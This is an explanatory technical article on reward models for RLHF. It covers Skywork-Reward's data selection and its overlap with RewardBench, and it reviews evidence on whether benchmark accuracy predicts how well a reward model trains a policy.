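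*reward-lens* (2026) measured how deep in ArmoRM and a Skywork classifier the score difference between two answers first reaches half its final size. In the Skywork classifier this happened about 90% of the way through the network, whatever quality the pairs tested. In ArmoRM it happened earlier on average, varied much more from pair to pair, and came earliest on pairs that tested correctness. The paper explains this by ArmoRM's use of several attributes and a gate. The result suggests that ArmoRM reaches its scores differently from an ordinary classifier, but it doesn't show whether ArmoRM's correctness score reflects how correct an answer is.

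Separate ratings are more clearly useful as controls. NVIDIA trained a policy to write answers that match a target rating for each attribute, then requested the maximum for helpfulness, correctness and coherence but only a 2 for complexity and verbosity. That policy scored 8.28 on MT-Bench, compared with 8.13 for one trained with PPO, and its answers were slightly shorter. This works only for qualities that have ratings. Neither NVIDIA's five attributes nor ArmoRM's 19 include flattery, so if annotators liked being flattered, the effect would be hidden inside the helpfulness score.

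## How did Skywork reach first place with 80,000 preference pairs?

In September 2024, Skywork AI, part of the Chinese company Kunlun, released two reward models that took first and third place on RewardBench. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 93.8 and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 92.5. NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron, the leader in June, was now fourth.

Both models are ordinary classifiers, with no separate ratings for each quality and no gating network. Skywork wrote on the larger model's page that it wanted to see how far a small set of public data and simple selection rules could go without a new algorithm or architecture. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) report in *Skywork-Reward* that they built the models on the chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 27B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and trained them for two passes over 81,973 preference pairs. RLHFlow's mixture was more than eight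 times as large.

### Where the pairs came from

| Source | Pairs | Who judged the answers |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-4 |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | People |
| Magpie Ultra | 27,785 | ArmoRM |
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3.1) | 29,682 | ArmoRM |
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3) | 2,030 | ArmoRM |
| Magpie Air | 42 | ArmoRM |

HelpSteer2 is NVIDIA's set of careful human ratings. In OffsetBias, the rejected answers look well written but contain specific errors, so a reward model can't do well on them by favouring length or polish. WildGuardMix contains refusals and compliant answers to harmful and harmless prompts.

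The other 59,539 pairs, 73% of the total, come from Magpie, a method for getting a chat model to generate its own training data. Chat models read conversations with markers that show who is speaking. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave a model only the marker that opens the user's turn, and the model continued the text with something a user might ask. They then sent that prompt back to the model in the normal way and collected its answer. The method needs no human writers or example questions. Generating three million conversations with Llama 3 8B took 206 hours of GPU time.

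The preference pairs in the Magpie sets that Skywork used were made by scoring five answers per prompt with ArmoRM, then keeping the best as chosen and the worst as rejected. Almost three quarters of Skywork's labels therefore came from ArmoRM, an earlier leader that had itself been trained partly on GPT-4's ratings.

Skywork's models still beat ArmoRM, by 3.0 and 1.7 points overall and by much more on Chat Hard, where they scored 91.4 and 87.3 against ArmoRM's 76.8. ArmoRM's labels may be more accurate than its test scores, because telling the best of five answers from the worst is easier than ordering two similar ones. The OffsetBias dataset probably helped too, since a Llama 3 8B reward model from its developers had already reached 81.8 on Chat Hard.

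### Cutting 378,000 pairs to 81,973

The full versions of these seven datasets held about 378,000 pairs, about 93% of them from Magpie. Liu and colleagues worried that Magpie would drown out the rest.

The team scored each Magpie pair by averaging ArmoRM's scores for its chosen and rejected answers, then kept the top 30% of the mathematics pairs, the top 30% of the coding pairs and the top 10% of everything else. This is a slightly odd way to rank pairs, because the average ignores the gap between the two answers. For example, a pair with scores of 0.18 and 0.16 (average 0.17) would rank above one with scores of 0.19 and 0.11 (average 0.15), although the second has the clearer winner. The rule favours prompts where even the worst answer is decent. The team found that it kept a good variety of gaps between chosen and rejected answers, but did not claim it was the best possible rule.

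Mathematics makes up 49.8% of the selected Magpie pairs and coding another 13.8%. The selection rates imply that the two together were only about 37% of the Magpie pool. The selection therefore shifted the data heavily towards the subjects in RewardBench's Reasoning section, which counts for a quarter of the score. Developers also want mathematics and coding ability from RLHF, and the team gave that as its reason for favouring them.

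ArmoRM often gave higher scores to Magpie Air, which Llama 3 8B had written, than to the Pro sets from 70-billion-parameter models. The team assumed the stronger models' data was better, so it subtracted 0.1 from every Air score and 0.05 from every score in the Llama 3 Pro set. After that, only 42 of roughly 98,000 Air pairs were selected.

Liu and colleagues suspected that ArmoRM rates answers from larger models unfairly. More specifically, ArmoRM may have favoured the Air answers because its backbone began as Llama 3 8B Instruct, the model that wrote them. Malik and colleagues later found that reward models slightly favour answers from their own backbone. But the models that wrote the Air and Pro answers had also written their own prompts, and Xu and colleagues rated some of the Pro prompts as harder, so the scores were not quite comparable. Skywork rejected ArmoRM's ranking of the datasets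 but still used its scores to pick the better answer within each pair.

The team handled the safety pairs differently. They marked a refusal as chosen for harmful prompts and a helpful answer as chosen for harmless ones. An early version of the reward model, trained on the other sources, already ordered most of the straightforward pairs correctly, so the team dropped the straightforward pairs. Adding all the adversarial pairs, which were written to trick a model into the wrong response, hurt the model's general accuracy more than it helped safety. The team kept only the adversarial pairs that the early model had already ordered correctly, which improved safety with almost no loss elsewhere.

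The Bradley–Terry loss pushes the model hardest on pairs it gets wrong. Those pairs may have bad labels or conflict with the rest of the data, in which case large updates from them make the model worse. It can therefore make sense to train on pairs the model already gets right.

The report says the team judged this trade-off on an internal validation set. On the page for the second version, Skywork describes the same effect as an improvement in Safety that largely preserved performance on Chat, Chat Hard and Reasoning. Those four categories are RewardBench's sections, so the team was probably watching its RewardBench scores while choosing its data.

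### How much the selection helped

Liu and colleagues trained the same two backbones separately on RLHFlow's mixture, the full pool and the final selection. The table shows RewardBench scores, with Chat Hard scores in brackets.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow's 700,000 pairs | 86.9 (67.3) | 88.1 (71.7) |
| Uncut pool, 378,000 pairs | 91.8 (84.5) | 92.6 (87.5) |
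| Final selection, 80,000 pairs | 92.5 (87.3) | 93.8 (91.4) |

Most of the improvement came from using different datasets, although the team's summary was "quality over quantity". Switching from RLHFlow's mixture to the full pool raised the 27B model's score by 4.5 points, and cutting the pool by almost four fifths added another 1.2. The cut raised the 8B model's score by 0.7 points, not much more than the standard error of roughly half a point.

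The cut greatly reduced the compute needed for training. Two passes over the selection cover only 164,000 pairs, while two passes over the uncut pool cover 756,000, about as many as one pass over RLHFlow's mixture. Liu and colleagues write that all three runs had the same number of updates, but that can't be right for the smallest set.

*Skywork-Reward: Bag of Tricks for Reward Modeling in LLMs* does not report a training run on 80,000 pairs drawn at random from the pool. Such a run would have shown how much the selection rules contributed beyond reducing Magpie's share of the data.

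In 2025 Malik and colleagues compared Skywork's data with the 270,000 GPT-4o-labelled pairs that the Allen Institute had used for its Tülu 3 models. They trained several backbones on each set separately and on both together, then tested the resulting models on RewardBench 2. The table gives the best score for each combination.

| Backbone | Tülu pairs | Skywork pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
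| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |

Skywork's 80,000 pairs produced better scores in every direct comparison than the other dataset, which was more than three times as large. Skywork's data was much better for teaching a model to stay on topic (92.3 against 76.2 with the Llama backbone) and much worse for factuality (62.5 against 75.4). Every backbone scored highest when trained on both sets, and the researchers found that training on only part of either one lowered scores.

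The Skywork pairs did less well in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues ran PPO on a policy that initially averaged 54.1 across nine tests. Two reward models trained only on Skywork's pairs raised it to 57.0 and 58.5. Reward models with similar backbones trained on the Tülu pairs, with or without Skywork's, raised it to between 59.5 and 60.7, excluding three deliberately poor models. The PPO prompts came from the Tülu data, which put Skywork's pairs at a disadvantage.

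### Eight loss functions

The team also tried seven alternatives to the standard loss, all on the 27B model:

| Loss | What it changes | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | – | 93.8 |
| Bradley–Terry with temperature | Divides the score difference by a constant | 93.7 |
| Focal | Gives less weight to pairs already in the right order | 93.6 |
| Focal with penalty | Also discourages near-ties | 93.4 |
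| Hinge | Stops pushing once the difference reaches a set margin | 93.3 |
| Tempered log | Replaces the logarithm with a differently shaped curve | 92.9 |
| Margin squared error | Pushes the difference towards exactly the margin | 92.3 |
| Cross-entropy | Pushes chosen scores above zero and rejected scores below it | 87.6 |

None of the more complicated losses scored higher than Bradley–Terry here, but the top five scores are within half a point of one another, so the experiment doesn't show that Bradley–Terry is better than its closest alternatives. Its lead over the focal loss comes entirely from the Chat section, where the difference is about five pairs out of 358.

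The two worst results are easier to explain. Margin squared error is

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big)^2.$$

The loss penalizes a score difference above the margin as much as one equally far below it. With a margin $m$ of 1, a pair scored in the right order by three points has a loss of 4, and so does a pair scored in the wrong order by one point.

Cross-entropy loss treats each answer separately, pushing the scores of preferred answers above zero and those of rejected answers below it, whereas Bradley–Terry depends only on the difference between the two scores. A mediocre answer can beat a bad one and lose to a good one, in which case cross-entropy pushes its score in both directions. The Chat score fell to 74.9, but cross-entropy had the highest Safety score of the eight losses, 94.0, perhaps because a harmful answer is bad whatever it is compared with.

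NVIDIA's scaled loss had gained 1.2 points, but it also used the strength of each preference, which none of Skywork's eight losses did.

### The overlap with RewardBench

Nathan Lambert found the overlap between Skywork's training prompts and RewardBench's soon after the release. A list of the matches on Hugging Face dates from no later than 9 October 2024. His note, which he posted under the username natolambert, counts 673 matching test prompts. Added up by section, with the sizes that Lambert and colleagues give for each part of the benchmark, they come to:

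| Section | Matching prompts | Share of section |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 37 of 358 | 10% |
| Chat Hard | 41 of 456 | 9% |
| Safety | 65 of 740 | 9% |
| Reasoning | 530 of 1,431 | 37% |
| Total | 673 of 2,985 | 23% |

More than half of the mathematics prompts matched. The 297 code matches are less serious than they look, because RewardBench includes the same 164 problems in six programming languages. Five languages had 50 to 53 matches each and the sixth had 44, so Lambert's script probably found the same 50 or so problems in each language.

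Some matches could not have been chance. The script counts every shared run of 7 to 13 words, so an unbroken match of $L$ words scores $7L - 63$. The top match, a prompt for a guessing game about the user's personality, scored 2,128. That corresponds to 313 identical words in a row, excluding one-letter words, which the script ignores.

Most of the matching training prompts came from Magpie Ultra. Argilla, which develops tools for building datasets, had announced it as the first open synthetic dataset made with Llama 3.1 405B. Llama was supposed to have invented these prompts. Lambert wrote that he would never have expected a Magpie dataset to be contaminated, and thought Meta had probably trained Llama on some of the prompts.

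Meta need not have trained on RewardBench for this to happen. LLMBar, one of RewardBench's sources, took some of its prompts from popular training sets such as Alpaca, and a company training a chat model could easily use the same sets. Xu and colleagues also found that Magpie works even on models that were not trained to predict the user's side of a conversation. They suspected that such models still memorise what instructions tend to look like. Llama 3.1 405B seems to have memorised some instructions word for word. Lambert did not settle where each prompt came from.

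RewardBench's maintainers then flagged every model on the leaderboard that they knew had been trained on the dataset. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* says Skywork's intentions are hard to determine, but takes the episode as proof that the team knew how to select existing data that does well on a popular benchmark. That is a reasonable reading of the selection rules, whatever caused the overlap.

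Skywork was not the only developer with the problem. Liu and colleagues ran Lambert's script on other datasets:

| Dataset | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow's 700,000 pairs | 800 | 15,349 |
| Skywork 80K, version 0.1 | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork 80K, version 0.2 | 460 | 445 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |

Overlap with the test isn't enough to put a model in first place. RLHFlow's mixture matched more of the test than Skywork's did, but the models trained on it scored 5.6 to 5.7 points lower.

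The 4,957 pairs that Skywork removed for version 0.2 all came from Magpie Ultra. Removing them eliminated 92% of the training prompts that shared phrases with test prompts. The few hundred that remained still matched 460 test prompts, so the number of matched test prompts fell by only about a third. Liu and colleagues considered the remaining matches scattered and probably harmless.

### Why the cleaned models scored higher

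Anyone who suspected that the overlap had inflated the scores would have expected them to fall after the cleaning. They rose slightly:

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, version 0.1 | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 | 92.5 |
| 8B, version 0.2 | 94.7 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 96.7 | 93.1 |
| 27B, version 0.1 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 | 93.8 |
| 27B, version 0.2 | 96.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 | 94.3 |

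Reasoning had by far the most matches, and the 27B model gained two points there. From then on, Liu and colleagues put "contamination" in quotation marks, arguing that real contamination would have raised the first version's scores.

That argument is hasty, but this overlap might still not have helped. Lambert's script compared only prompts. The answers in Magpie Ultra came from Llama 3.1 405B, and ArmoRM had chosen between them, so a matching prompt did not reveal RewardBench's answers or which one was right. On a mathematics question, ArmoRM could have chosen a wrong solution, and the reward model would then have been trained on the wrong preference for a question from the test. The team similarly suggested that many of the removed pairs reflected preferences different from RewardBench's. It looked through the removed prompts, found nothing unusual, and left a proper study of the answers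 for later.

The gains of 0.5 and 0.6 points are also about the size of the standard error, and cleaning was not the only change, since the team held back some Magpie pairs during retraining to decide when to stop. Better evidence comes from training on a version of the data without any matching pairs, which gave virtually identical scores. The overlap therefore seems to have added little or nothing to Skywork's RewardBench scores. This finding may not hold for datasets that also contain a test's answers.

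The small gain from cleaning the data did not carry over to RewardBench 2, a later benchmark whose prompts are mostly new. Malik and colleagues measured 75.8 for the first 27B model and 75.3 for the version trained on cleaned data. The first 8B model scored 73.1, and Liu and colleagues list its cleaned-data version at 71.8 in their 2025 paper on Skywork's second generation. The first versions had evidently learned something beyond the old test prompts, since both scored well above ArmoRM's 66.5.

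The cleaned models' lead over ArmoRM looks smaller in the same 2025 paper's averages over seven benchmarks, where the 27B model scored 71.2, the 8B model 69.1, and ArmoRM 67.4. ArmoRM beat both on RM-Bench, the test of style bias.

Developers who switched versions had to adjust for a change in the scale of the scores. In Skywork's example, a word problem about sharing apples has one correct and one incorrect solution. The first 27B model scored them 9.19 and −17.88, and the version trained on cleaned data scored them 0.56 and −8.50. Both models scored the correct solution higher, but a filter that kept only answers above 5 would have accepted it before the update and rejected it afterwards.

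### The models Skywork kept back

In October 2024, Skywork's version 0.2 was first on RewardBench, 0.2 points ahead of NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward. Other teams were already building on Skywork's data and models, and Skywork later used the cleaned pairs as the starting point for its second generation of reward models.

After the first release, the team inspected the 80,000 pairs again, partly by hand and partly with several language models, and cut them to 66,000. The 27B model then scored 96.3 and the 8B model 94.9. Adding 20,000 carefully selected pairs from the Magpie data the team had earlier discarded raised the scores to 96.8 and 95.5. The 27B model then made about half as many mistakes as the one that had taken first place.

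Skywork did not release these models. Liu and colleagues wrote that the models needed more testing in RLHF, and that it was unclear whether their scores reflected "overfitting or genuinely improved reward signals". The doubt was justified even if the training data contained no test questions. A team that keeps changing its training set and checking the results on the same 2,985 pairs will tend to keep changes that raise the score on those pairs, including some that don't improve the model otherwise.

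## Did a higher leaderboard score mean a better reward model?

Others besides Skywork doubted the value of a few more points on RewardBench. By mid-2025 the leaderboard listed 166 reward models, and the top scores had passed 95. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models were either derived from a Skywork model or trained on very similar data. They called this stagnation and dated it from September 2024, the month of their own first release. They had an interest in making this argument because they were promoting a successor, but results on newer tests mostly support them.

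### Variations on a Skywork model

Developers who wanted to climb higher mostly kept Skywork's weights or data and changed the scoring layer, the loss or the backbone. Five families stood out:

- GRM keeps the language model's original output layer next to the new scoring layer and trains both, so that the hidden states stay useful for writing text. The aim is a reward model that copes better with unfamiliar prompts.
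- URM predicts ratings for several qualities, each as an average and a spread. A wide spread marks the rating as uncertain.
- QRM predicts several quantiles of each rating, which can describe a lopsided or two-peaked distribution. A gating network then combines the ratings, as in ArmoRM.
- INF-ORM uses a 70-billion-parameter Llama backbone. Its developers had GPT-4o grade how much better each chosen answer in Skywork's data was, and gave pairs with a larger gap more weight in the loss, much as NVIDIA had.
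- LDL keeps the Gemma 2 27B backbone. The initials appear to stand for label distribution learning, in which the training target is a spread of plausible scores instead of a single value.

Liu and colleagues ran these models on RewardBench and six newer tests. The last column below leaves RewardBench out of the average.

| Model | RewardBench | All seven tests | Six newer tests |
|---|---|---|---|
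| FsfairX 8B | 84.7 | 67.5 | 64.6 |
| GRM Llama 3 8B | 91.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 8B, version 0.1 | 92.5 | 70.1 | 66.4 |
| URM 8B | 92.9 | 69.9 | 66.1 |
| QRM 8B | 93.1 | 69.5 | 65.5 |
| Skywork 27B, version 0.2 | 94.3 | 71.2 | 67.4 |
| QRM 27B | 94.4 | 65.0 | 60.1 |
| LDL 27B | 95.0 | 71.0 | 67.0 |
| INF-ORM 70B | 95.1 | 73.8 | 70.2 |

None of the 27B versions with a modified loss beat Skywork's original on average. LDL effectively tied with it and beat Skywork's version 0.1, which averaged 70.5. At 8 billion parameters, URM and QRM gained about half a point over the Skywork model on RewardBench and lost slightly more than that on the newer tests. INF-ORM beat Skywork's 27B model on all seven tests, but its backbone is more than twice as large, so the new loss may have contributed little to the improvement.

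QRM 27B is the most striking evidence that a high RewardBench score can mislead. It scored almost ten points higher than FsfairX on RewardBench but 4.5 points lower on the newer tests. On human votes it got 52.3%, barely better than guessing. This evidence needs some caution, because the same model scored 76.7 on the difficult RewardBench 2, above both of Skywork's 27B models. It may have real blind spots, or its unusual scoring layer may not have run properly on the tests where it did badly.

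The rest of the table is less dramatic and probably more typical. Skywork's 27B model scored 9.6 points higher than FsfairX on RewardBench, but 2.8 points higher on the newer tests.

### What the newer tests added

RM-Bench separates substance from style. Its right and wrong answers differ very little in content, sometimes by a single word that introduces an error, and the test presents them in plainer and more elaborate styles. In the easy comparisons the right answer has the more impressive style. In the normal ones the styles match, and in the hard ones the wrong answer looks better. Liu and colleagues report these accuracies:

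| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 20B | 79.4 | 74.2 | 62.8 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 80.4 | 71.5 | 55.8 |
| Skywork 27B, version 0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| LDL 27B | 92.4 | 75.2 | 45.5 |
| INF-ORM 70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |

Skywork's model and ArmoRM are almost equal when the right and wrong answers are written in the same style. Skywork's model leads by 8.5 points when style favours the right answer and trails by 13.7 when it favours the wrong one, so style strongly affects how it ranks answers. It was trained on OffsetBias, a dataset meant to prevent this.

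PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) comes from the Berkeley group behind Chatbot Arena. One half has 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on answers from 20 chat models. The other half uses prompts with checkable answers from five tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, code and instruction-following. Each prompt has 32 answers, all from the same model, so the wrong answers are mistakes that a model made on its own, and the reward model can't spot them by recognising a weaker model's writing. The team dropped most prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right.

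In LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, Skywork's first 27B model agreed with human votes on difficult prompts 56.6% of the time, while NaiveVerbosityModel, a baseline that judges by length, agreed 59.8% of the time. Yet when the team used each reward model's choices to rank 20 chat models, Skywork's ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the human ranking, the highest of any reward model tested. Errors on single answers can average out over thousands of comparisons, but they matter much more in training, where each score affects what the policy learns.

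RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness across 49 kinds of everyday task. GPT-4 rated the answers against principles written for each prompt, and people checked the data. Its main addition is a best-of-N test, in which the reward model must rank the best answer above several worse ones at once. Skywork's 27B model did this 61.5% of the time, compared with 66.1% for GPT-4o as a prompted judge.

JudgeBench pairs correct and incorrect answers to hard questions about specialist knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. INF-ORM scored 70.2 on it and GPT-4o scored 59.8. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, reached 86.2 at its highest effort setting, so the answers are hard to judge without long reasoning but not impossible.

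RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are unpublished questions that real users asked a chatbot. The first RewardBench took its prompts from existing tests, many of which developers also use to evaluate chat models. In the new benchmark's section on precise instructions, Malik and colleagues took all four answers to each prompt from the same model. One answer obeys a rule such as avoiding the letter "u" and three break it, so general writing quality does little to identify the correct one.

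Its most original section, called Ties, has questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one and give the right answers similar scores. Suppose it gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.6, "violet" 2.2 and the wrong answer "brown" 1.0. The gap between the worst right answer and the wrong one is 1.2, more than the spread of 0.8 among the right answers, so the model passes both parts of the test. If "brown" scored 1.8, the order would still be correct, but the gap would shrink to 0.4. A policy trained on those scores would then gain more reward by switching from "violet" to "red" than by switching from "brown" to "violet".

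### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

These tests are harder, but they still only measure whether a reward model prefers the right answers. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* describes how the Berkeley team trained policies with different reward models in September 2024, an experiment that RewardBench's developers had left for later.

The team started with 8,000 prompts and used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to generate 16 answers to each. Nine reward models then scored all 128,000 answers. For each prompt, the answer a reward model scored highest became the chosen answer, and the answer at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one, with the same rank for all nine models. The team trained a copy of Llama on each of the nine sets of pairs using DPO, so the copies differed only in the reward model used to pick the pairs. It then put the copies on Chatbot Arena for six days of anonymous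 voting.

| Reward model that picked the pairs | RewardBench | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | – | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | – | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 87.6 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 89.0 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 90.4 | 1189 |
| None (Llama before DPO) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork 8B, version 0.1 | 92.5 | 1176 |
| Skywork 27B, version 0.1 | 93.8 | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 90.2 | 1173 |
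| Nemotron-4 340B | 92.0 | 1172 |

Each Arena score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The best policy scored 44 points higher than the worst, which means people would prefer it in about 56% of votes between the two. Four of the nine reward models, including the three that scored highest on RewardBench, did not improve Llama.

For the seven models with a RewardBench score in the table, the correlation between that score and the policy's Arena score works out at −0.85. The lowest-scoring of the seven produced the best policy. But the team had chosen popular, high-scoring models, so the result can't be extended to reward models that score 60. Seven models are also very few, and most of the vote margins overlap. The result is enough to rule out using RewardBench to choose among the leaders, but it doesn't show that high scores do harm.

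Accuracy on PPE's human votes predicted the outcome much better, with a correlation of 0.77. That is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. With only nine policies, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and the team had compared many combinations of metric and subject. Both the test votes and the votes on the policies came from the same website, whose users may share a taste for certain styles. Four members of the team had also helped build the winning Athene models, although anonymous voting makes this less of a concern.

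A reward model's accuracy in its weakest subjects predicted the outcome slightly better than its average accuracy. The team suggests that a policy can exploit any subject where the reward model is inaccurate. This is plausible for PPO, but in DPO the pairs are fixed, so the policy can't search for weak spots. A simpler explanation would be that bad labels in one subject hurt the policy more than slightly better labels elsewhere help it.

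### Better at selecting than at training

Malik and colleagues measured how well RewardBench 2 scores predicted results in both best-of-N sampling and PPO training. In the best-of-N experiment, an early version of Ai2's Tülu 3 8B wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the one it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's average RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its selected answers was 0.87. The score on the factuality section was the best single predictor of that quality.

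The team deliberately used a weak model to write the answers. Stronger models got more of their 16 answers right, which left the reward models less to choose between. A better reward model should therefore help less when a strong model writes the answers, and the correlation would probably be weaker too.

PPO told a different story. The runs in which Skywork's pairs fell behind the Tülu pairs were among 17, each with a different reward model and the same Tülu policy, which averaged 54.1 before training:

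| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine with a Tülu backbone and matching training prompts | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two with a Tülu backbone, trained only on Skywork's pairs | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three with a Llama 3.1 8B Instruct backbone | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three trained to be bad, on reversed preferences | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

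The three reward models built on Llama had the highest test scores and picked the best answers, but barely improved the policy. Tülu and Llama 3.1 Instruct were both trained from the same pretrained Llama model, yet the mismatch between them still lowered the score by about four points. The gap remained when the team weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Malik and colleagues give no single correlation for PPO. In their data, it is 0.72 over all 17 runs but −0.72 without the three bad reward models, so a single figure would mislead. Among the nine well-matched models, a difference of almost 19 points on RewardBench 2 had no visible effect on the policy. RM-Bench, PPE and the first RewardBench failed in much the same way on these runs, so the harder questions had not solved the problem.

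The advice to match the reward model's backbone to the policy may not always hold. Liu and colleagues trained a Llama policy with reward models from three families. The Qwen-based one produced a better policy than an older Skywork model built on Llama. They used other prompts and reward models, though, so the backbone mismatch could still have hurt the policy, with better training data outweighing the harm.

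### When the scores are too close together

A result from Princeton suggests one reason why picking answers and training on them can come apart. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses the distances between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied a quantity they call reward variance. For a prompt $x$, it is

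$$\text{Var} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big],$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two answers drawn independently from the policy. It is high if the reward model clearly separates the answers that this policy tends to write.

Suppose a policy writes three answers equally often. One reward model scores them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Both rank the answers correctly, so both have perfect accuracy. But the variance of the first model's scores is about 0.107, while the second's is about 0.000067, 1,600 times smaller. The second model's scores are so close together that they give the policy almost no signal about which answers to write more often.

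Razin and colleagues proved that the time the policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance. For the second reward model, this minimum time is about 12 times as long. Multiplying all its scores by 40 would remove this gap in the toy example, so the team put all reward models on a common scale in its experiments. On that scale, low variance means that a reward model's larger score differences are between answers the policy hardly ever writes.

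The team also proved, under simplified assumptions, that a perfectly accurate reward model can be slower to improve the policy than one that gets almost every pair wrong. The inaccurate model can be faster because it gives one good answer a far higher score than all the others. No real reward model looks like this, but the proof shows that accuracy alone can't guarantee fast training.

The experiments are closer to practice. The team used ArmoRM as a stand-in for human judgement and trained five reward models to imitate its preferences. Some learned mostly from answers by the policy (a small Pythia model), and others from answers by other models in UltraFeedback. A sixth reward model used ArmoRM's scores, moved closer together without changing their order.

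That sixth model was 100% accurate but improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes, one of the imitations worked better than ArmoRM, although ArmoRM's scores defined success. With longer training, the policies trained on imitations levelled off sooner, and some could get worse as they exploited the reward model's errors.

The team then compared several measurements with the policy's improvement after one pass over the data:

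| Measurement of the reward model | Correlation with improvement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on other models' answers | −0.51 |
| Accuracy on the policy's answers | −0.28 |
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Variance and accuracy, averaged | 0.94 |

These figures come from a handful of reward models. One was designed to be accurate and slow, which partly explains the negative values for accuracy. Training on the policy's own answers instead of other models' answers raised the variance from 0.31 to 0.63 and accuracy on the policy's answers from 58.7% to 66.0%, but accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers fell from 76.2% to 63.0%. A public leaderboard can only test reward models on other models' answers, so it would have ranked these two in the wrong order.

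High variance alone isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance for every policy. Training with this model increased its own scores the most, but the policies did not improve correspondingly because the model was often wrong. Which of the four worked best depended on the policy.

This fits the split Malik and colleagues found. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. In PPO, the same reward model may separate one policy's answers well and another's poorly. Malik and colleagues did not measure variance in their PPO runs, so we can only guess whether it explains why the Llama-based models failed.

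### What accuracy tests are good for

The obvious argument for accuracy tests is that they take little time and labour. RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes for an 8-billion-parameter model on one kind of high-end graphics card. The Berkeley experiment needed nine training runs and 12,190 votes to compare nine models, and nobody could have done that for all 166 on the leaderboard.

Accuracy tests also detect badly broken reward models. The worst of the models trained on reversed preferences scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2, far below random guessing, and using it for PPO training lowered the policy's average score from 54.1 to 38.0. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good score is necessary but not sufficient for RLHF, which seems right.

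RewardBench was a better test than its top 20 suggests. Among the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues used for PPO, its scores correlated at 0.97 with those on RewardBench 2. Leaving out the three bad models lowers that only to about 0.90. The two tests agreed less on models from other developers, which the team says may mean that those developers had tuned their models to RewardBench. Its questions were still of some use, but years of selecting models by their answers had made the highest scores less informative.

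Better training data may also bring test scores and policy quality back together. Liu and colleagues trained two policies with reinforcement learning, using two of Skywork's older reward models and two from its second generation. The policy columns average four chat tests:

| Reward model | RewardBench | All seven tests | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen 2.5 7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
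| Skywork 8B, version 0.2 | 93.1 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Skywork 27B, version 0.2 | 94.3 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 4B | 93.4 | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4 | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

For both policies, the order of the results matches the seven-test average. RewardBench alone would have put the old 27B model above the new 4B one. Even if the new models' test scores are inflated, the policy results are unaffected because they come from different tests. But the prompts for reinforcement learning came from the same pool as the new models' training data, which gave those models an advantage over the older ones. The sample is also small, with only four reward models, all from one company.

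Malik and colleagues recommend that developers who plan to use PPO copy a top reward model's training recipe instead of downloading the model. The developers would start from their own policy's backbone, train it on the same preference pairs, and then run the tests to check that nothing went wrong. Published weights are enough for best-of-N, but this approach requires the training data.

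## When does a reward model that writes out its reasoning do better?

A classifier scores an answer in a single pass, and running it again returns the same score. A generative reward model writes text before it gives its judgement, so it can work through a suspicious step in a proof, which a classifier can't do. The text may contain criteria, a critique or the model's own solution. Developers can use more computation on one judgement by allowing a longer text, or by sampling several judgements and combining them.

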